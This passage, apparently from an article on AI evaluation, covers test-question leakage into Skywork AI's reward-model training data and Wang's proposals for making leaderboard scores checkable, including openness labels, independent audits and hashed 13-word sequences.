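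Skywork AI described its searches for leaked questions, which were more thorough than the one Lambert ran on version 0.1. But other people can't find what the company missed from a description alone. The company had not noticed the overlap in its first collection until the RewardBench team reported it.

It is unclear why the company withheld the data. Wang accepts that a developer may have good commercial reasons, but worries about the incentives. The post compares the situation to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they offer an average price for both, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if a leaderboard gives equal credit to scores that outsiders can check and scores that they can't, developers who publish their data may stop doing so, because publishing makes their mistakes easier to find and gains them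 nothing in return.

Wang suggests that leaderboards label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, depending on how much its developer has released. Unlike a flag for known leaks, these labels wouldn't reward developers for hiding their data. But they wouldn't show whose data is clean, since public and private datasets alike may or may not contain test questions. A more direct test would be to train the same language model with each reward model and compare the results. Wang notes that this would be expensive, but it wouldn't require access to the developers' data and would be harder to game.

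A company that can't publish its data could let an independent group run the usual data checks on its servers and publish the counts. It could also release checksums of every 13-word sequence in its prompts, so that a benchmark's maintainers could search for exact matches to their questions without reading the prompts. This search would miss paraphrased questions.
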